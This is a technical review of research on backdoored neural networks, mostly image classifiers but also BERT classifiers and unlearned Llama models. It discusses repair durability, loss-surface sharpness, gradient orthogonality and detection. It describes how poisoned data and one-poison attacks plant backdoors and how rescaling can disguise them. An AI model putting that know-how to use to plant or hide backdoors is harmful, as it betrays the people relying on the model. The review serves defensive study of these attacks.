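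One of their new methods creates a barrier by raising the loss at the midpoint of the line. It left the weights fairly close to the original and protected less well than a method that rewards distance. Adding random noise to every weight and then fine-tuning also worked better than the deliberate barrier. This suggests that a barrier is often a side effect of moving far away and gives limited protection by itself. It also gives some support to the suspicion that permuted copies remove backdoors partly because they damage the network before retraining it.

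Distance predicts much less in language models. In *Distance Is Not Enough*, Chen, Hsieh and colleagues (2026) compared 30 unlearned versions of Llama 3.2 models with 1 and 3 billion weights. They fine-tuned each version on a mixture of retained and forgotten data and measured how much of the forgotten material came back. The rank correlation between distance and recovery was −0.36, where −1 would mean that greater distance always went with less recovery. The correlation was −0.10 when versions made by their own method were excluded, and it was positive for the larger model alone.

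Their alternative score depends on which weights changed, and is high when the update falls on weights that matter more for the forgotten data than for the retained data. Its correlation with recovery was −0.78, or −0.74 without their own method. As in the two-weight example, if a linear layer's weight multiplies an input that is zero on the retained data, fine-tuning on that data cannot change the weight, so it cannot undo a repair made there. This argument is weaker when the attacker also has some of the forgotten data, as in the retraining test for backdoors, but the score still predicted recovery in that case.

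Zhu and colleagues build a similar idea into a backdoor repair. They measure the distance from the backdoored weights W₀ as

(W₀ − W)ᵀF(W₀ − W),

where the matrix F gives more weight to directions that strongly affect the network's predictions on a chosen set of images. Their training objective rewards this distance when F comes from images altered to imitate the trigger, and penalises it when F comes from clean images. The better of two versions averaged 12.5% attack success after retraining on the ten attacks, close to true-trigger repair, with 84.2% clean accuracy.

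In an ablation on four attacks, training on the altered images alone left an attack success rate of 65.7% after retraining. Adding the reward for distance and a term that limits the size of the image changes reduced this to 6.8%. Zhu and colleagues added the two terms together, so the result does not isolate the effect of moving the weights.

No one appears to have published interpolation curves for backdoored language models and their repaired versions. The unlearning results are a reason not to assume that the pattern seen in image classifiers, particularly the link between distance and durability, also holds for language models.

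### Clean and backdoored networks from one starting point

A purified model differs from a clean one, which never had the backdoor, and the more basic comparison is the straight line between a backdoored network and a clean one. The closest measurement for networks with the same random initial weights again comes from Siddiqui and colleagues, who trained one network on all of CIFAR-10 and another without the 500 forgotten pictures. They found a high barrier on the straight line between the two.

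The missing 1% of the data probably didn't cause the barrier. Frankle and colleagues found barriers even between networks that shared their initial weights and all their training data. Siddiqui and colleagues also interpolated the averages stored for batch normalisation instead of recomputing them, which could have raised the barrier. A clean and a backdoored network trained separately from the same random weights would most likely have a barrier between them too.

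A shared pre-trained network would make a better starting point. Min and colleagues fine-tuned clean and backdoored ResNet-18s from the same ImageNet weights, for CIFAR-100 and for Tiny-ImageNet. On CIFAR-100, the clean network had 79.7% accuracy and the BadNets network 78.9%. Given Neyshabur and colleagues' results on fine-tuning, we would expect clean loss to stay low on the line between such a pair. The value of t at which the backdoor returns on that line could also be compared with the value on the repair curves. If the two were about the same for an ordinary repair, an early return would not be a sign that the repair was incomplete.

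## Curvature around backdoored and clean solutions

Curvature describes how the loss bends in every direction around one network, whereas a straight line between two networks covers only one direction in weight space. Some methods for removing backdoors rely on the idea that backdoored networks sit at sharper points of the loss surface than clean ones, so that moving to a flatter point removes the backdoor. Measurements of this difference in sharpness conflict, partly because researchers measured different losses.

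### How to measure sharpness

The Hessian H is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, with one row and one column per weight. For a small change δ to the weights,

L(w + δ) ≈ L(w) + gᵀδ + ½δᵀHδ,

where g is the gradient at w. Each eigenvector of H is a direction in weight space, and its eigenvalue is the curvature in that direction. The largest eigenvalue, λ_max, gives the curvature in the most sharply curved direction. The trace, Tr(H), is the sum of all the eigenvalues, so dividing it by the number of weights gives the average curvature. A ResNet-18 has about 11 million weights, which makes its Hessian far too large to write out, but software can estimate λ_max and the trace by multiplying H by chosen vectors.

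Another measure of sharpness is the largest rise in loss within a small radius ρ:

sharpness = max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ρ of L(w + δ) − L(w)

At a minimum, the gradient g is zero, and the largest increase in loss within a distance ρ of the weights is about ½ρ²λ_max, where λ_max is the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian. Elsewhere, the slope adds about ρ‖g‖, which is the larger term when ρ is small. A network can therefore look sharp simply because it is not at a minimum of the loss being measured.

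### The evidence that backdoored networks are sharper

Karim, Al Arafat and colleagues (2024), in *Fisher Information guided Purification against Backdoor Attacks*, argue that a backdoored network reaches a sharper minimum because it has to learn both clean and poisoned data. They trained PreAct-ResNet18s on CIFAR-10 and estimated each Hessian from a single batch of 200 images. For four attacks, the largest Hessian eigenvalue, λ_max, ended well above its value for a clean network. The gap was clearest late in training, after clean accuracy and attack success had levelled off.

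The table shows the paper's figures for four attacks, before and after repair with ANP pruning or with FIP, the paper's own method. FIP fine-tunes the network on clean images with a penalty on the trace of the Fisher information matrix, which approximates the trace of the Hessian.

| Attack | λ_max before | Trace before | λ_max after ANP | λ_max after FIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 573.8 | 6,625.8 | 8.42 | 2.79 |
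| Blend | 715.5 | 7,598.3 | 8.65 | 2.43 |
| Trojan | 616.3 | 8,046.4 | 9.41 | 2.74 |
| Dynamic (input-aware) | 564.2 | 7,108.5 | 11.34 | 1.19 |

Four other attacks started with λ_max between 514 and 718. ANP does not explicitly penalize curvature, so its low values are better evidence for a link than FIP's.

The flattening penalty accounts for only a small part of FIP's effect on the backdoor. Without the penalty, FIP still reduced attack success from about 100% to between 2.7% and 6.4% on eight attacks. With it, the range was 0.1% to 2.6%.

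### Triggered images with their true labels

Karim and colleagues describe the minima as sharper for clean data in their introduction. According to their appendix, however, they computed the Hessian on training images with their true labels, including the triggered images, so the loss they used is neither the clean loss nor the backdoor loss. If the batch matched the 10% poisoning rate, about 20 of its 200 images had the trigger. A working backdoored network gives those images the attacker's label, so its loss on them is high and the network is not at a minimum of the loss they used.

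The choice of labels can also change the Hessian itself. For cross-entropy loss on one image, the Hessian has two parts:

H = JᵀSJ + Σ_k (p_k − y_k)·∇²z_k

Here z_k is the network's logit for class k, p_k is the predicted probability, and y_k is 1 for the labelled class and 0 for the others. J contains the gradients of the logits, and S depends only on the predicted probabilities. Changing the label therefore affects only the second part, which is close to zero when the network confidently predicts the label. For a backdoored network given a triggered image with its true label, p_k − y_k is close to 1 for the target class and close to −1 for the true class, so the second part can be large.

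After a successful repair, this contribution mostly disappears. FIP's repaired BadNets network classified 87% of triggered images as their true labels, and a clean network would also classify most of them correctly. Some of the gap in λ_max between backdoored networks and the others may therefore come from the labels and be weak evidence about the curvature of clean loss or backdoor loss.

### What the smoothness theorem proves

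Karim and colleagues support their measurements with a theorem about smoothness constants. A loss is L-smooth if its gradient changes by at most L times the distance between any two weight vectors:

‖∇L(θ₁) − ∇L(θ₂)‖ ≤ L·‖θ₁ − θ₂‖

If a loss is L-smooth, no eigenvalue of its Hessian can exceed L. In the theorem, the loss has smoothness constant L_c on clean samples and L_b on triggered samples with their true labels. The theorem concludes that L_c < L_b and that the loss on the combined data is L_b-smooth.

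The inequality L_c < L_b depends on an informal argument. The backdoored network has a large gradient on a triggered image with its true label. Karim and colleagues reason that a small change to a few backdoor-sensitive weights would make the network stop responding to the trigger, which would sharply reduce the gradient. The same change would barely affect clean images. The argument is plausible, but it does not follow from the theorem's stated assumptions.

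Even if the inequality holds, it doesn't show that a backdoored network is sharper than a clean one. A smoothness constant is an upper limit on curvature across a whole loss surface. On the combined data, the limit L_b applies at both the clean and the backdoored network's weights, and the actual curvature at either point could be far below it.

The two-weight classifier gives a counterexample. Its Hessian on an input x is p(1−p)·xxᵀ, where p is the predicted probability of class +1. Since p(1−p) is at most 0.25, the smoothness constant is 0.25 for the clean inputs (1, 0) and (−1, 0), and 0.5 for the triggered input (−1, 1). So L_c < L_b, as in the theorem. But the clean model (3, 0) and the backdoored model (3, 6) both give each of these inputs a logit of 3 or −3. In both cases p(1−p) is 0.045, so the two models have identical Hessians on any mixture of the three inputs.

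When the triggered input is given its true label, the gradient of the loss has length 1.35 at the backdoored model and 0.07 at the clean one. For a small radius, the worst-loss measure would therefore make the backdoored model look about twenty times as sharp, although both models have the same curvature.

### Separate measurements on clean and triggered images

For each attack, Wu and colleagues estimated one Hessian from clean images and another from triggered images, using 1,024 randomly chosen CIFAR-10 images. They used the same architecture and poisoning rate as in most of Karim and colleagues' tests, and both groups used the PyHessian software.

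On clean images, most of the backdoored networks were at relatively flat points. The exception was WaNet, with a λ_max of 176.2. Wu and colleagues call this very sharp, but it is less than a third of nearly every initial value Karim and colleagues report. The triggered images with true labels could explain much of the difference, though the groups also trained their networks separately.

On triggered images, the loss surface was flatter than on clean images for LF, SIG and TrojanNN, which use the same trigger for every image. It could be very sharp for input-aware, SSBA and WaNet, whose triggers vary between images. It was also very sharp for BadNets, even though that attack uses a fixed patch. Wu and colleagues suggest that the patch strongly activates one path through the network, which makes some layers very sensitive.

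The two groups disagree most clearly about repairs. After ANP, λ_max fell in Karim and colleagues' tests, but Wu and colleagues found that both the clean and the triggered loss surfaces became sharper. Wu and colleagues warn that the Hessian on triggered images is meaningless for a repaired network, because the network is no longer at a minimum of the loss on those images. The same objection applies to Karim and colleagues' backdoored networks, which are not at a minimum for triggered images with true labels. The disagreement over ANP remains, however, because Wu and colleagues also found sharpening on clean images, where the objection does not apply.

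Wu and colleagues compare backdoored networks with each other and with repaired ones, but not with clean networks, so "relatively flat" does not mean as flat as a clean network. A fair comparison would need several clean and backdoored networks with similar training loss, because curvature also depends on confidence. In the two-weight classifier, raising w₁ from 3 to 6 divides the curvature of the clean loss by 18 without changing any predictions on clean inputs.

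### Rescaling the layers

Dinh and colleagues objected more generally in 2017 that rescaling the neurons of a ReLU network can make the Hessian's eigenvalues arbitrarily large without changing the network's function.

Suppose a network with one hidden neuron, f(x) = v·max(0, ux), is trained to output 1 when x = 1. With loss ½(uv − 1)², every solution has uv = 1, and the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian at a solution is u² + v². This eigenvalue is 2 when u = v = 1 and about 100 when u = 10 and v = 0.1, even though the two networks give the same output for every input.

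Karim et al. and Wu et al. both report raw eigenvalues and don't describe a correction for scale. Networks with the same architecture and training will usually have similar scales, so some comparisons are still informative. But poisoning may change the scale of some weights, and an attacker could rescale the finished network to make it look as sharp as they like.

One solution is to limit each weight's change relative to its current size. Multiplying a weight by 10 then also multiplies its permitted change by 10, and the permitted changes can still produce the same set of functions.

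### Fine-tuning with sharpness-aware minimisation

FT-SAM, one of the repairs that Min and colleagues tested, limits changes in this way. Zhu, Wei and colleagues, in *Enhancing Fine-Tuning based Backdoor Defense with Sharpness-Aware Minimization* (2023), developed it after finding that ordinary fine-tuning barely changed a backdoored network. They fine-tuned a PreAct-ResNet18 with a Blended backdoor on 5% of the clean data for 100 epochs. Attack success fell only from 97.7% to 82.2%, and most neurons in the last convolutional layer kept nearly the same weight norms. They attribute this to the network already fitting the clean images, which left fine-tuning little to correct.

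They also measured how much each neuron's activation changed when they added the trigger to an image. The neurons that responded most tended to have large weights. FT-SAM therefore minimises the worst clean loss within a region that allows larger changes to larger weights:

minimise over w: max over ε of L_clean(w + ε), subject to ‖T⁻¹ε‖ ≤ ρ

T is a diagonal matrix of the absolute values of the weights. FT-SAM changed the neurons with large weights much more than ordinary fine-tuning did, and afterwards the triggered images no longer formed a separate cluster in the network's features.

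This is evidence that larger changes to those neurons help remove the backdoor. It is weaker evidence that the backdoored network was initially sharp, because the argument for the method is based on the size of the weights rather than a comparison of curvature with clean networks.

SAM's advantage over ordinary fine-tuning also depends on the test. In Karim and colleagues' experiments, FT-SAM reduced attack success for Blend to 2.1%, but ordinary fine-tuning reduced it to 4.8% with only 1% of the clean data. A point where the clean loss is flat can still be close to the backdoor. In Min and colleagues' test, retraining quickly restored the backdoor after FT-SAM.

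### Chosen weight changes in language classifiers

In *CLIBE*, Zeng, Chen and colleagues (2024) looked for a different kind of sensitivity in BERT and RoBERTa, two language models they fine-tuned to classify text. The triggers were general features of the text, such as style or sentence structure, so there were no fixed words to search for. Zeng and colleagues asked whether a small weight change could make a backdoored classifier give the attacker's label to text without the trigger.

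Their detector works as follows:

1. Choose a few ordinary texts that the classifier assigns to one class, and a different class as the suspected target.
2. Adjust the query, key and value matrices in one attention layer until the classifier assigns those texts to the suspected target. The change to each weight is relative to its size, and a limit applies to each column of each matrix.
3. Run the altered classifier on other texts from the first class and measure how strongly it favours the suspected target.
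4. Repeat this for other pairs of classes, and flag the classifier if the results for any pair are unusually consistent across texts.

Almost any classifier can be altered to mislabel a few texts. In a backdoored classifier, the change tends to carry over to other texts, which Zeng and colleagues attribute to neurons that normally respond to the trigger. They tested their detector on 1,544 backdoored and 960 clean classifiers and presented the results at a security conference in 2025. For backdoors that work on text from any class, the average AUC was above 0.98, meaning that the detector rated a randomly chosen backdoored classifier more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean one over 98% of the time. The detector still worked when the attacker replaced the layer it examined with that layer's clean pre-trained weights, so the sensitivity does not depend only on the backdoor's traces in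 that layer.

This loss differs from both clean loss and backdoor loss because it scores ordinary text against the attacker's label. Before the weight change, it is high even for a backdoored classifier. Zeng and colleagues also compared the Hessians of ten backdoored and ten clean classifiers after the change, and found smaller eigenvalues in the backdoored ones. This doesn't contradict Karim and colleagues' results, which concern a different loss at a different point in weight space.

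Zeng and colleagues prove a version of the effect for a simple network that applies one weight vector w to each element of a sequence. Elements of ordinary class −1 inputs have mean −μ, and the trigger shifts the mean of the first element by μ_t, which is perpendicular to μ. The theorem sets ‖μ_t‖ = ε‖μ‖/√2, with ε below 0.25. If μ is large enough and both networks perform well, some change to w of relative size at most ε makes the backdoored network misclassify nearly all ordinary class −1 inputs, while the clean network misclassifies few of them under any such change.

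The reason is roughly that the trigger can raise the network's response by at most ‖w‖·‖μ_t‖, which is enough to change the label in a backdoored network. A change to w of relative size ε can raise the response to an ordinary element by ε‖w‖·‖μ‖, which is √2 times the trigger's maximum. A fainter trigger means that a smaller weight change can have the same effect. The theorem therefore covers faint triggers and doesn't establish the same sensitivity for a conspicuous patch.

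### Why backdoors survive random noise

Random weight changes gave a very different result in Zhao and colleagues' experiments. They added Gaussian noise to each weight of their backdoored networks, with a standard deviation equal to the difference between the two networks at that weight. This moved each network by about the distance between the two. The table gives the results as percentages, averaged over 50 draws for each pair of networks.

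| Network and data | Clean accuracy | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| VGG, CIFAR-10 | 21 and 24 | 97 and 91 |
| ResNet, CIFAR-10 | 12 and 10 | 95 and 97 |
| ResNet, SVHN | 13 and 11 | 51 and 42 |
| VGG, SVHN | 22 and 16 | 79 and 62 |

On CIFAR-10, the noise destroyed most of the networks' ability to classify clean images but left attack success above 90%. In a separate test, 1,000 noisy copies of one backdoored network also had low clean accuracy and high attack success. Damage alone therefore doesn't remove these backdoors. If damage helps explain why permuted copies lose their backdoors, the retraining on clean images must also contribute.

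High attack success does not necessarily mean that the network still responds to the trigger. A network that puts every image in the target class has 100% attack success and, on CIFAR-10, 10% clean accuracy. The noisy ResNets are close to these figures. The noise might have activated the backdoor for every image, as the changes chosen by Zeng and colleagues do for text.

This explanation can't fully account for the VGG figures. Only 10% of clean images belong to the target class, so a network with 21% clean accuracy must correctly assign at least 11% of all clean images to other classes. It therefore assigns at most 89% of clean images to the target class, compared with 97% of triggered images. The trigger still had some effect, and measuring how often the noisy networks gave clean images the target label would show how much.

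A backdoor can survive random noise in the weights and still be disabled by small changes in a few directions, because a random change to millions of weights usually moves only a tiny distance in any one direction. With 10,000 weights, that distance is typically 1% of the change's total length. If a change of length 2 in one particular direction would disable a backdoor, a random change would need a length of around 200 to move as far in that direction.

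Near a minimum of the loss, a random weight change of length ρ raises the loss by about ½ρ²·Tr(H)/n on average, where Tr(H) is the trace of the Hessian and n is the number of weights. The worst change of that length raises it by about ½ρ²λ_max, where λ_max is the Hessian's largest eigenvalue. With Karim and colleagues' BadNets figures and 11 million weights, the estimated increase is nearly a million times as large in the worst direction as in an average one. This approximation shows why random noise is a poor test for directions in which the loss rises sharply, although Zhao and colleagues' noise was much too large for it to predict their results.

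ANP prunes the neurons most sensitive to harmful weight changes. In Karim and colleagues' tests, it reduced BadNets' attack success from 100% to 6.9% and kept clean accuracy at 87%. Random noise had nearly the opposite effect in Zhao and colleagues' CIFAR-10 networks, which had a similar patch backdoor.

### Training a backdoor to be flat

Karim and colleagues also tested an attacker who trains for flatness by adding their smoothness penalty while training a BadNets network on poisoned data. Increasing the penalty's weight from 0 to 0.5 reduced attack success from 100% to 76% and clean accuracy from 93.0% to 91.7%. They take this as a sign that a smoother network is harder to backdoor.

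The trade-off is not universal, since Pham and colleagues' flat backdoors kept 100% attack success. Wu and colleagues' LF, SIG and TrojanNN networks also had flatter surfaces on triggered images than on clean ones, without an added flatness term. Sharpness may be a common side effect of some attacks, but a backdoor can work without it.

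## Are the clean and backdoor tasks orthogonal and linear?

In the two-weight classifier, the backdoor depends on a weight that clean training never changes. *Exploring the Orthogonality and Linearity of Backdoor Attacks* (Zhang, Cheng et al., 2024) looks for a similar separation in real image classifiers. It proposes that clean and backdoor gradients are nearly perpendicular and that the neurons carrying the backdoor respond almost linearly. It also proposes that these two properties help explain why defences work on some attacks and fail on others.

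### The two measurements

Orthogonality here is an angle. Zhang and colleagues take 1,024 clean images and 1,024 triggered ones, compute the average loss gradient over all the network's weights for each batch, and find the angle between the two gradients:

angle = arccos[ g_c·g_b / (‖g_c‖·‖g_b‖) ]

At 90°, a small training step on the clean batch leaves the average loss on the triggered batch unchanged, to first order.

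To measure linearity, they rank the neurons in each layer by how strongly they contribute on triggered images and keep the top 3%. They then add random noise to the inputs of this sub-network and fit a linear regression that predicts the changes in each layer's output from the changes in the input. The score is the regression's R², the share of the variation in output changes that it explains.

This kind of linearity describes how signals pass through a network with fixed weights, so it does not determine how the network behaves along straight paths in weight space. For example, the four-neuron network from the discussion of curve repair is linear in its inputs, but its backdoor fails halfway along the straight line between two working copies.

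The choice of neurons may also partly explain a high R². ReLU leaves positive inputs unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. When a neuron's input is far above zero, small noise passes through and R² is 1, but when the input is centred on zero, ReLU blocks half of the noise and R² falls to about 0.73. Neurons with very high activations on triggered images are likely to have inputs far above zero. Zhang and colleagues offer a similar explanation for the linearity they found, and report scores of 0.98 and 0.99 for two smoother activation functions that are also nearly linear for large inputs.

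### The argument that backdoors persist

The theory treats poisoned training as learning two tasks in sequence, the backdoor first. When Zhang and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with the BadNets patch, attack success was already 100% at epoch 10, while clean accuracy was 71% and later rose to 94%. They also made the training explicitly sequential, with 10 epochs on poisoned data followed by 100 epochs on clean images only. Attack success was still 100% after this training, and clean accuracy was 91%.

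They then replace the network with a linear approximation, using neural tangent kernel theory, which describes very wide networks whose weights barely move during training. If θ_b is the weight vector after the backdoor stage and θ_c the one after the clean stage, the approximation is

f(x, θ_c) ≈ f(x, θ_b) + ∇f(x, θ_b)·(θ_c − θ_b).

The orthogonality assumption is that ∇f(x_b, θ_b) is perpendicular to θ_c − θ_b for every triggered training input x_b. Theorem 3.4 concludes that f(x_b, θ_c) = f(x_b, θ_b), so the backdoor persists.

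The proof's only step is to set the second term to zero. In the linearised network, that term is the entire change in the output, so setting it to zero assumes the conclusion, that clean training does not change the response to the trigger. Whether real training meets this condition is an empirical question, which the measured angle only partly answers. The angle compares two average loss gradients at a single point, whereas the assumption concerns the output gradient for every triggered input and the whole movement of the weights during the clean stage.

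Theorem 3.6 relaxes the assumption. Let r_b be the mean squared error on triggered inputs after the backdoor stage, r̃_b the same error after the clean stage, and Δ(x_b) the change in output that clean training causes. Then

r̃_b ≤ 2r_b + 2·E[Δ(x_b)²],

which follows from the inequality (a + b)² ≤ 2a² + 2b². A further lemma bounds the last term:

E[Δ(x_b)²] ≤ (1/n_b)·‖(Φ_cᵀΦ_c)⁻¹‖²·‖r‖²·‖Φ_cᵀΦ_b‖²

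The columns of Φ_c and Φ_b are the output gradients for the clean and triggered inputs, n_b is the number of triggered inputs, and r contains the network's errors on the clean data after the first stage. The last factor is zero if every clean gradient is perpendicular to every triggered one.

The proof of the lemma requires Φ_c to be square and invertible, so there must be as many clean examples as weights. A ResNet-18 has far more weights than CIFAR-10 has examples, but the proof can be repaired. In this case, gradient descent on a linearised network makes the smallest weight change that fits the data, Φ_c(Φ_cᵀΦ_c)⁻¹r, and the same bound follows from that formula.

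The factor ‖r‖² matters as much as the angle. If the network already fits the clean data, r is close to zero, so clean training changes almost nothing and the backdoor survives regardless of the angle. This is the case in most clean fine-tuning, and it matches the earlier finding that ordinary fine-tuning barely changed a network with a Blended backdoor.

Zhang and colleagues also draw the converse conclusion from the bound, that clean training weakens the backdoor when the gradients overlap strongly. This doesn't follow, because a large overlap only makes the upper bound large, and the true error can still be anywhere below it.

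The linear approximation is also doubtful for networks of ordinary size. *On the Disconnect Between Theory and Practice of Neural Networks* (2023) reports that weights move a long way during training, even in networks wider than those used in practice. Extra width also did not reduce forgetting of earlier tasks once the networks trained to convergence on each task, although theory predicts that it should.

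### Measured angles and failed repairs

The table gives the angles and linearity scores that Zhang and colleagues measured in CIFAR-10 networks, along with the attack success (%) that remained after each of four repairs. Fine-pruning and ANP remove neurons, while NAD and SEAM retrain the network to forget the backdoor.

| Attack | Angle, epoch 10 | Angle, epoch 100 | Linearity | Fine-pruning | NAD | ANP | SEAM |
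|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 72.37° | 78.79° | 0.99 | 1.5 | 0.9 | 3.8 | 1.5 |
| TrojanNN | 67.49° | 75.24° | 1.00 | 1.9 | 8.6 | 11.9 | 0.5 |
| Dynamic (patch) | 67.60° | 73.83° | 0.99 | 0.4 | 1.7 | 4.5 | 1.6 |
| Lira (generated noise) | 62.37° | 72.78° | 1.00 | 60.4 | 100 | 21.7 | 2.0 |
| Blend | 60.84° | 72.63° | 1.00 | 5.9 | 2.2 | 14.1 | 2.0 |
| SIG (wave pattern) | 59.18° | 72.16° | 0.77 | 79.1 | 96.5 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
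| Input-aware | 60.56° | 70.72° | 0.99 | 1.5 | 1.2 | 2.4 | 3.3 |
| Invisible (sample-specific) | 62.42° | 69.96° | 1.00 | 0.0 | 1.7 | 2.2 | 1.8 |
| WaNet (warping) | 62.30° | 65.44° | 0.82 | 1.9 | 1.3 | 1.7 | 2.0 |
| DFST (image style) | 58.86° | 64.47° | 0.79 | 0.1 | 4.5 | 16.5 | 4.0 |
| Instagram (photo filter) | 63.53° | 62.41° | 0.82 | 0.6 | 2.1 | 3.5 | 2.3 |
| Reflection | 54.52° | 61.03° | 0.88 | 99.9 | 99.0 | 94.3 | 27.0 |
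| Composite | 39.98° | 42.95° | 0.68 | 91.3 | 93.9 | 94.9 | 52.4 |

A clean network had a final angle of 42.27° and a linearity of 0.47. Zhang and colleagues do not explain which two gradients they compared to get this angle. If both came from clean images, gradients from two batches of the same task can be 42° apart, and the gradient from Composite's triggered images is no further than that from the clean gradient.

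They expect pruning and unlearning to work best when the angle is large, because the backdoor's neurons should then be easier to separate from the rest. They link linearity mainly to detection, including detection from a network's weights.

The attacks at the two ends of the table fit the first prediction well, since every repair removed BadNets and none removed Composite, but those in the middle fit it poorly. Lira and SIG have angles above 72° and survived both fine-pruning and NAD, while WaNet, DFST and Instagram have smaller angles and survived neither. Across the 13 attacks, the rank correlation between the final angle and attack success after NAD is only about −0.26. The SEAM results fit better, because the only two attacks it left above 5% success have the two smallest angles.

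Linearity doesn't explain the exceptions either. Three of the four attacks that survived NAD have linearity scores below 0.9, but so do three that NAD removed, and the fourth survivor, Lira, scores 1.00. A trigger's resistance to repair also varies with the dataset. On the GTSRB traffic signs, all four repairs cut Lira's success rate to 1% or less, while the Instagram filter still had a 78% success rate after fine-pruning.

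SIG is also puzzling because Zhu and colleagues group it with Refool and Narcissus as a low-orthogonality attack, although its measured angle is 72°. Their results do suggest that the SIG backdoor overlaps with the clean task. One version of their repair lowered clean accuracy by 10.5 points for SIG and 8.9 for Narcissus, but only 1.9 for BadNets. So removing a backdoor can lower clean accuracy even when the angle between the average gradients is large.

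Changing one attack at a time gives better evidence than comparing different triggers. Zhang and colleagues trained networks in which a patch works only on images from one source class. The angle fell from about 79° to between 47° and 50°, probably because the network must recognise the source class before it can apply the backdoor. After NAD, the attack still succeeded 12% to 43% of the time, compared with less than 1% for the ordinary patch. That supports a link between the angle and resistance to repair. But the angle was nearly the same for all three pairs of classes, so it doesn't explain why attack success was 43% for one pair and about 12% for the other two.

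In a second experiment, they trained the network to be less confident in the attacker's label. Lowering the target confidence from 1.0 to 0.2 reduced the patch's angle from 79° to 66° and raised attack success after NAD from 1.8% to 17.8%. For a blended trigger, the angle fell from 79° to 63°, but attack success after NAD rose only from 0.3% to 1.5%.

### Is 70° close to perpendicular?

Zhang and colleagues count an angle of about 70° as orthogonal in a deep network. Seven of the 13 attacks meet this threshold at epoch 100, and the Invisible attack misses it by 0.04°. However, the theory's orthogonality assumption applies at the end of the backdoor stage, and only BadNets meets the threshold at epoch 10.

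They cite *Wide Neural Networks Forget Less Catastrophically* (Mirzadeh, Chaudhry and colleagues, 2021) for the 70° threshold. That paper measures angles between the gradients of tasks learned one after another, and mainly finds that wider networks have angles closer to 90° and forget less. Its discussion of angles sets no cut-off at 70°.

The cosine of 70° is 0.34, a substantial overlap. Two random vectors in n dimensions have a cosine of around 1/√n, which for a ResNet-18's 11 million weights is 0.0003, or an angle of 89.98°. The cosine at 70° is more than a thousand times larger.

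But random vectors are a poor baseline, since real gradients already have a lot in common. Both batches pass through the same weights, and adding a trigger leaves most of a photograph unchanged. The effect is clearest in the last layer. Zhu and colleagues point out that the gradient of an output with respect to its last-layer weights is the feature vector z(x) that enters the layer. The gradient of the loss is the outer product of z(x) and the prediction errors, so the cosine between two images' last-layer gradients is the cosine between their features times the cosine between their errors.

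After a ReLU, features are never negative, so two feature vectors can't be more than 90° apart. If the features are independent draws from a zero-mean normal distribution, with negative values set to zero, two such vectors have a cosine of about 1/π (0.32), or an angle of 71°. I wouldn't read much into how close this is to 70°, because the errors and the earlier layers also affect the full gradient. But the calculation does show that ordinary network features can overlap this much by chance.

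A better standard would be the angle between two unrelated tasks in the same network, such as recognising cats and recognising lorries, or between clean images and triggered images with random labels. Without such controls, we can't easily tell whether BadNets' 79° is unusually large. The angle also depends on the architecture. For BadNets, Zhang and colleagues measured final angles of 60°, 69° and 76° in networks with four, six and eight convolutional layers, and 47° in a ResNet-18 with Softplus activation. The attack succeeded at least 99% of the time in all four networks.

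The measurement may also be noisy. The WaNet warping trigger had an angle of 59.8° at 10% poisoning in the test of poisoning rates, but 73.8° in the test of target confidence, at the same rate and with full confidence. The two set-ups appear identical, yet the results differ by 14° and fall on opposite sides of the threshold, so differences of a few degrees between attacks mean little.

### What the angle predicts

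Mirzadeh and colleagues derive an exact formula for how one training step on a new task changes the loss on an old one. For a small clean step with learning rate η, it gives

change in backdoor loss ≈ −η·‖g_c‖·‖g_b‖·cos(angle).

Every angle in the table is below 90°, so every cosine is positive. If the gradients for triggered images use the attacker's label, as the definition of the backdoor task implies, a small clean step lowers the backdoor loss in all 13 networks. With both gradients of length 1 and a learning rate of 0.01, the backdoor loss falls by 0.0034 at 70° and by 0.0073 at 43°. Clean training would then strengthen the backdoors with the smallest angles most. This fits Composite's resistance to repair, but is the opposite of what Zhang and colleagues infer from their bound.

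It also helps reconcile two claims in their account that seem to conflict, that orthogonality makes a backdoor persist in theory and that it makes the backdoor easier to remove in practice. Ordinary clean training has no first-order effect on an orthogonal backdoor, so the backdoor persists. A repair that finds the backdoor's neurons can remove them with little harm to the clean task, which doesn't rely on them.

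When the angle between the clean and backdoor gradients is above 90°, clean training works against the backdoor. In the two-weight classifier with weights (3, 6), the average clean gradient is (−0.047, 0) and the gradient for the triggered input (−1, 1) is (0.047, −0.047), so the angle between them is 135°. Zhang and colleagues treat a larger angle as more orthogonal, which would make 135° more orthogonal than 90°. The angle also doesn't account for the gradients' lengths, which are why clean training erodes the backdoor so slowly here.

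If clean training strengthened the backdoor on half of the triggered images and weakened it on the other half, the average backdoor gradient could be perpendicular to the clean gradient even though the backdoor changed on every image. The angle between the gradients also describes only one setting of the weights, and both gradients change as the weights move. It can't establish that the backdoor has its own neurons, or that adding the weight changes for two tasks would preserve both.

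The table also can't show whether backdoors with small angles persist under clean training, because its networks were trained on poisoned images throughout, which kept reinforcing the backdoor. Only the experiment with separate stages removed that reinforcement, and it used BadNets, with an angle of 71° when clean training began. Repeating it with Composite would be a much stronger test of the theory.

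### Orthogonal triggers in solvable models

Other researchers define orthogonality in input space, by whether the trigger points in a different direction from the features that distinguish the classes. They study models simple enough to solve exactly.

*Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks* (Peinemann, Arnold et al., 2025) proves that a single poisoned example can be enough to plant a backdoor. For a linear classifier, the attacker picks a random direction and places one example x_p at distance r along it, with the attacker's label. In high dimensions, a random direction is nearly perpendicular to all the clean inputs. The attacker needs to know the size of the training set, the largest input length R and some training settings, but none of the clean examples.

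The classifier minimises hinge loss, which penalises any example whose score is below 1, plus a penalty on large weights. While the poisoned example x_p scores below 1, it adds C·r² to its own score, where C is the weight of the hinge loss and r is the norm of x_p. If no clean input has a cosine above τ with x_p, the n clean inputs, with norms of at most R, can subtract at most C·n·τ·R·r. A large enough r makes the difference exceed 1, so the trained classifier must learn the poisoned example. At test time, the attacker adds a multiple of x_p large enough to outweigh any clean input's score.

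With τ = 0, it is enough for r to exceed 1/√C, however many clean examples there are. Otherwise the required distance grows roughly in proportion to n, so the guarantee may require an extreme input. In experiments, much smaller distances gave 100% attack success. Peinemann and colleagues don't examine whether a defender could detect the poisoned example. They also prove that if the clean data have zero mean and zero variance along the poison direction, the clean and poisoned linear models agree on every clean input. The two-weight classifier shows the same exact separation.

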